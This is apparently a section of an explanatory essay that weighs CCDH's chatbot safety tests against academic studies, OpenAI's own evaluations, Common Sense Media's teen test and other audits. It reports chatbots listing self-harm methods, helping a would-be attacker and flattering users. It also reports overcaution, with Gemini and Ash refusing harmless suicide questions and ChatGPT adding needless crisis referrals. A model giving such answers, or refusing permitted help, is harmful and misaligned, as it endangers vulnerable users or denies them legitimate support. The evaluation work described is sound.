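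A yes-or-no label could also rate a model that answers in part as worse than one that refuses, even if its harmful answers were milder, because a partial answer gives a scorer more to object to. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for "safe completion", which means giving as much help as is safe instead of simply refusing. CCDH argued that this prevented harmful answers less effectively than the older approach, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). Some of CCDH's examples are hard to excuse as milder, partial answers. When asked about common methods of self-harm, GPT-5 listed six, while GPT-4o told the user to seek help.

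GPT-5 offered to continue the conversation in 99% of its responses and GPT-4o in 9%, according to CCDH's slides from May 2026, published by Better Internet for Kids (2026). This difference is far too large to be due to chance. Such an offer can be harmless, for example if the chatbot proposes to help find a counsellor, but after a harmful answer it can encourage a vulnerable user to go further. Criticism of GPT-5 for these offers is better supported than the claim that it gave more harmful answers than GPT-4o.

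### The charge of sensationalism

CCDH gives its reports titles that sound like verdicts, such as *Fake Friend*, *Killer Apps* and *The Illusion of AI Safety*. The subtitle of *Fake Friend* says that ChatGPT "betrays vulnerable teens". Charities and newspapers often use lurid titles, which don't make a count wrong. Some claims inside the reports are a bigger problem. In *Fake Friend*, Ahmed wrote that 53% of harmful prompts produced dangerous outputs, but 53% is the share of responses that were dangerous. The share of prompts that produced at least one dangerous response was 60%, so the error did not exaggerate the result. He also called the failures "deliberately designed features". CCDH argues that companies train chatbots to please users, which is a serious point, but nobody can tell from a count of harmful answers what the designers intended.

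CCDH also compared the 66% harm rate for eating disorders with the 41% in its 2023 test, and concluded that ChatGPT had not improved. But the 41% included image generators and disguised prompts, and the chatbots' rate on plain prompts had been 23%. The 2025 prompts were also different, so the comparison cannot show whether ChatGPT had become safer or more dangerous.

News organisations added their own exaggerations. Quinn's headline, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, presented the share of responses that offered to continue as the share that encouraged harm. Education Week wrote that 47% of the harmful responses in *Fake Friend* led to a message encouraging further harmful behaviour, but CCDH had said this about only some of that 47%. Newser wrote in its headline that chatbots encouraged violence, but only Character.AI did so explicitly in CCDH's test. CCDH did not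 write these headlines, but a publicity campaign built on single percentages makes such mistakes likely.

Gizmodo's writer found the insights in *Killer Apps* "limited in their scope and statistical rigor", and "eyebrow-raising at the very least". Both descriptions are fair. The sample was small for ranking chatbots with similar scores, but Perplexity helped every time, which is troubling even without a significance test.

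CCDH's own answer is that "the stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once," as it said when it released *Safety Not Found*. By that standard, a harm rate of 43% is as much a failure as one of 53%, and the margins of error don't matter. No chatbot in *Killer Apps* would pass either, except possibly one of the two that usually refused. But CCDH also uses its percentages to say that one model is worse than another, or that a company has failed to improve, and the margins matter a great deal for those claims.

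## How the tests compare with academic studies and laboratories' own testing

CCDH's staff write the prompts, send them and label the answers. Academics, AI companies and other non-profits test the same chatbots on many of the same subjects but divide the work differently, so readers can check CCDH's percentages against their results.

### Questions graded by risk

The closest academic counterpart is a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, published in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025 by Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research organisation, and ten colleagues. The team wrote 30 questions, ranging from requests for statistics to requests for instructions. Thirteen clinicians then rated how much a direct answer to each question could help someone to harm themselves (Petrova, 2025, *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*). The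 team used the average ratings to sort the questions into five levels, from very low to very high risk.

The researchers sent each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each and collected 9,000 responses. Two of them coded each response as direct if it gave specific information, or indirect if it deflected, generalised or refused. They ran the test in October 2024 through cloud services for developers, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. OpenAI's objection to CCDH's use of the API therefore applies to this study too.

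None of the chatbots directly answered a very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. For questions that clinicians rated between these extremes, the risk level made little difference. ChatGPT directly answered 73% of low-risk questions and 78% of high-risk ones. Claude directly answered 69% of high-risk questions, and Gemini answered 20%. The odds of a direct answer to a low-, medium- or high-risk question did not differ statistically from the odds for a very-low-risk one, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Well Responding to Low and High Risk Suicide Questions*.

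Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, who later reran the test on newer models, report in *Beyond Simulations* (2026) that five of the questions were high-risk and six very high-risk. ChatGPT never gave direct answers to the six very high-risk questions, but it did so most of the time for the other five. A single rate for all eleven, about 35%, would have hidden this difference by suggesting that ChatGPT failed occasionally at both risk levels.

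McBain's team also split the judging. The clinicians decided which questions were dangerous, and the coders decided only whether the chatbot had answered. CCDH's researchers make both decisions at once when they label a response harmful, which leaves more room for a scorer's expectations to affect the result. The drawback of the McBain team's method is that the label "direct" doesn't distinguish a bare answer from one surrounded by good advice.

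The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* calls the study the most methodologically robust evidence so far. The study still has weaknesses that critics would recognise from CCDH's work. Its questions were impersonal and asked outside any conversation, and its clinicians were a small convenience sample. It was also published ten months after testing, compared with about one month for *Fake Friend*.

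### CCDH's prompts in other hands

Stamatis and colleagues also ran 30 of CCDH's prompts on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 through the API, to compare OpenAI's models with a mental-health chatbot called Ash. Most of the team work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

GPT-5 gave harmful responses to 12% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm, 18% of those about eating disorders and 31% of those about drugs. These rates average about 20%, far below the 53% CCDH reported for GPT-5 in October 2025. GPT-5 offered to continue the conversation in about 48% of responses, averaged the same way, compared with 99% in CCDH's test. CCDH used 120 prompts and its own scorers, and either difference could explain the gap. Commercial interest probably doesn't explain it, because Slingshot had nothing to gain from making GPT-5 look safer.

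The newer models did worse, with the same average at 52% for GPT-5.1 and 43% for GPT-5.2. CCDH's broader point is that a new model can be less safe than the one it replaces. GPT-5.1's result is better evidence for this than CCDH's own comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

### How OpenAI scores its own models

AI companies report their safety tests of a new model in a document called a system card. In the tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), another language model checked whether each response broke OpenAI's policies. The score, "not_unsafe", is the percentage of responses that did not, which equals 100% minus the harm rate. OpenAI's older test questions had become too easy to distinguish between models, so the company added a harder set of long conversations resembling those of real users.

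In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5's faster version handled requests for illicit help better than GPT-4o but was significantly worse on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI separated these differences from smaller ones that it attributed to chance, while CCDH made no such distinction when it compared the two models. OpenAI's researchers also reread the sexual content and judged it to be of low severity. They had to do this by hand because "not_unsafe", like CCDH's label, does not distinguish mild failures from serious ones.

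Severity matters more in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 during training. Each answer got a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward was the two multiplied together. A severe violation scored 0 for safety, so it got no reward, however useful the answer was. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. If the model also explained why it refused and suggested a safe alternative, both helpfulness and the reward might rise to 0.7.

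To evaluate the trained models, the team took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and generated four answers to each. An automated grader labelled every answer safe or unsafe, then rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. It also sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and "dual-use", meaning requests that look legitimate but could serve a harmful purpose. Yuan and colleagues report that the new training made the remaining unsafe answers less severe. CCDH's yes-or-no label could not have shown this improvement.

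The same paper weakens OpenAI's objection that *Killer Apps* counted public addresses and maps as help for an attacker. Under Yuan and colleagues' policy, a model should refuse a user who clearly expresses an intent to harm, even if it would normally be allowed to give the information. This policy is close to CCDH's standard, at least in the scenarios where the opening messages made the intent clear.

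OpenAI, unlike CCDH, can see which safeguards acted on a conversation and how often a problem occurs among its users. But OpenAI writes the policy, trains the model and chooses the grader, and outsiders can't rerun a test built on users' private conversations. CCDH has no chatbot to sell, and its chat-interface tests cover the product as the public gets it, including any safeguards that fail.

### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

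Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October 2026, is a larger test than any CCDH has run on a chatbot. The organisation's staff sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched a teen mode on 18 August and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT pointed to a hotline, a professional or other medical help in 77% of those cases before the launch and 74% after. The share of responses naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share encouraging the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

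Common Sense Media ran the same prompts twice, so its test measures change better than CCDH's comparisons across years. But it can't isolate the effect of teen mode, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks. Common Sense Media acknowledges this. It also acknowledges that it did not calculate how often its scorers agreed, a figure also missing from CCDH's work.

Common Sense Media and CCDH differ on what ChatGPT tells teenagers. Common Sense Media, whose testing ended on 28 September, found that ChatGPT did not generally provide self-harm methods or plans for restrictive eating. About two weeks later, CCDH ran *Safety Not Found* and labelled 41% of first answers harmful. The model may have changed in between, but the choice of questions and the definition of harm are more likely explanations. It is hard to say how far apart the two results are, because Common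 Sense Media described its finding in general terms.

Common Sense Media nevertheless rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s, largely because the chatbot often failed to direct teenagers in crisis to help. Its ratings combine how severe a harm would be with how likely it is, and a product should detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, according to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. The 95% standard is more useful than CCDH's position that safeguards must not fail even once, because a company could conceivably meet the 95% standard.

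The two tests broadly agree on parental alerts. According to Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, OpenAI said Common Sense Media's new accounts lacked alerts because much of the testing took place before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking. OpenAI said the necessary wait was about three hours, and Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been through that wait and others had not.

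CCDH had linked its accounts at least a day ahead, so the objection does not apply to its results. The quick alerts to its British and Irish parent accounts are hard to reconcile with Common Sense Media's conclusion that the system depends on weeks of earlier conversations. Common Sense Media tested only from the San Francisco Bay Area, and CCDH's American account triggered no alert either, so alerts may depend on the user's country as well as the account's history.

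The Youth AI Safety Institute, the part of Common Sense Media that ran the test, is also funded differently from CCDH. Its funders are philanthropists and technology companies, including makers of products it rates. In this case it urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product altogether, but its funding might lead a sceptic to suspect it of leniency, whereas CCDH's critics suspect exaggeration.

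| Test | Who wrote the prompts | Who judged the answers | Runs | Harmless questions | Who can repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, *Fake Friend* | CCDH staff | CCDH staff | 20 per prompt through the API | A few mild ones, with no separate score | Anyone, from the printed prompts |
| McBain's team | Researchers | Clinicians rated questions, researchers coded answers | 100 per chatbot | Yes | Anyone with the questions; another team has done so |
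| OpenAI, safe-completion paper | Real users | An AI grader | 4 per model | Yes, scored for helpfulness | OpenAI |
| Common Sense Media | Its researchers, with expert advice | Testers and clinicians | Before and after launch | Yes, prompts needing no crisis resource | Others in part, from quoted examples |

### Tests built on long conversations

The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of a 2019 agreement between governments and technology companies on terrorist content, released results for 11 chatbots from its Elevate benchmark in November 2026. The persona in *Killer Apps* already wanted to attack someone. Elevate covers an earlier stage, when a person is exploring an extremist idea or dwelling on a grievance, and a chatbot can fail by making the grievance worse.

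Specialists in violent extremism checked that the scenarios were realistic, and the Elevate team then generated conversations between each chatbot and a simulated user. A chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges give it a failing score. Mackenzie Rice, who works on the benchmark, said in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) that the team did not require unanimity because people disagree about where the risk begins at this stage. CCDH's scorers settle their disagreements by discussion and publish a single label. The Elevate team has invited researchers to ask for its data and tools, according to dpsorg. A chatbot's score on Elevate would not confirm or refute its score in *Killer Apps*, because a chatbot could refuse to help plan an attack and still flatter the beliefs behind it.

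A Canadian audit comes closer to settling the dispute about the API. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit Technical Brief* (2026) reports tests of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude both as consumer products and through the API, which measured how much safety the consumer version added. The researchers tested Meta AI only as a consumer product. Of 420 attempts to extract harmful material over several messages, 145 (35%) succeeded in full. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, add that after one Gemini update some kinds of harm became more common and others less, but the overall failure rate stayed about the same and so didn't show these changes.

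### Why harmless questions matter

A chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made only of dangerous requests. Researchers who want to detect over-refusal therefore add control questions that resemble the dangerous ones but should be answered, such as a teenager's question about how to help a suicidal friend.

The suicide study shows how much control questions can change a ranking. Gemini looks far safer than ChatGPT on high-risk questions alone, because it answered 20% of them directly and ChatGPT answered 78%. But Gemini also answered only 25% of the very-low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics, so much of its apparent caution was a general tendency not to answer questions about suicide. ChatGPT's fault was that it often avoided low-risk requests for support, including one for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, as 404 Media reports.

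Ash is a more extreme case. It gave harmful responses to fewer than 10% of CCDH's prompts on each theme, much better than most of the OpenAI scores, but it directly answered only about 5% of the very-low-risk suicide questions. Stamatis and colleagues would say that a mental-health service has good reasons to answer such questions differently from a search engine. That may be right, but readers can debate it only because the test included harmless questions.

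OpenAI's helpfulness scale deals with the problem in another way, since a model that refused everything would be 100% safe but get the lowest mark for helpfulness. Common Sense Media tested for unnecessary crisis referrals, because a chatbot could do well on referrals by adding a hotline to every message. Its testers included 30 prompts about ADHD that needed no crisis resource, and ChatGPT gave one in response to 27 of the 30.

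With little extra work, CCDH could pair each core prompt with a harmless question on the same subject and publish both results. This would help CCDH's case, because a company could no longer suggest that the only way to pass is to refuse everything.

### Failures in a test and failures in use

None of these question sets measures how common harmful responses are in real use, because the testers choose the questions. CCDH avoided this problem in its January 2026 study of Grok by sampling 20,000 images made for real users. It judged 65% of them sexualised and estimated from the sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

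With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise. If 3 million is 65% of the total, Grok made about 4.6 million images, and 23,000 of those would correspond to only about 100 in the sample. Sampling error alone then gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Neither margin accounts for mistakes in judging what is sexualised or how old someone looks. An image also can't show whether the person in it agreed to it, so 3 million is not a count of images made without consent.

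Even so, the Grok study is CCDH's strongest evidence about what an AI product does in practice. CCDH didn't choose the prompts, so it can't be criticized for choosing unrealistic ones. It could do the study because Grok's images were public. It couldn't do the same with ChatGPT's conversations with teenagers, which are private and which only OpenAI can sample.

Companies sometimes publish such measurements. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on a fixed set of messages and found that sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was about 64% lower than in GPT-4o. In live traffic it fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, so in this case the artificial test was a good guide to the real change. CCDH has no way to measure live traffic.

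Slingshot's audit of Ash shows how small a failure rate can look in real use. In a random sample of 20,000 conversations, reviewers found three in which a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources. That is 0.015% of the sample, but about 0.6% of the 536 or so conversations that Ash's safety system had flagged or clinicians had confirmed as involving suicide or self-harm. Both rates are probably too low, because clinicians read only conversations that an automated judge had picked out. Even a low rate can affect many people. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users by OpenAI's count, so a failure that affected one user in 10,000 each week would affect more than 100,000 people.

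OpenAI used data of this kind to dispute Common Sense Media's finding that hotline referrals had fallen, telling Fried that its own larger-scale figures showed hotlines appearing more often for under-18s over the same period. The two findings could both be true, because Common Sense Media repeated a fixed set of prompts, while real teenagers may have changed what they asked. Common Sense Media has called on OpenAI to share data and the results of its internal safety assessments with independent evaluators, who could then check the company's claim.
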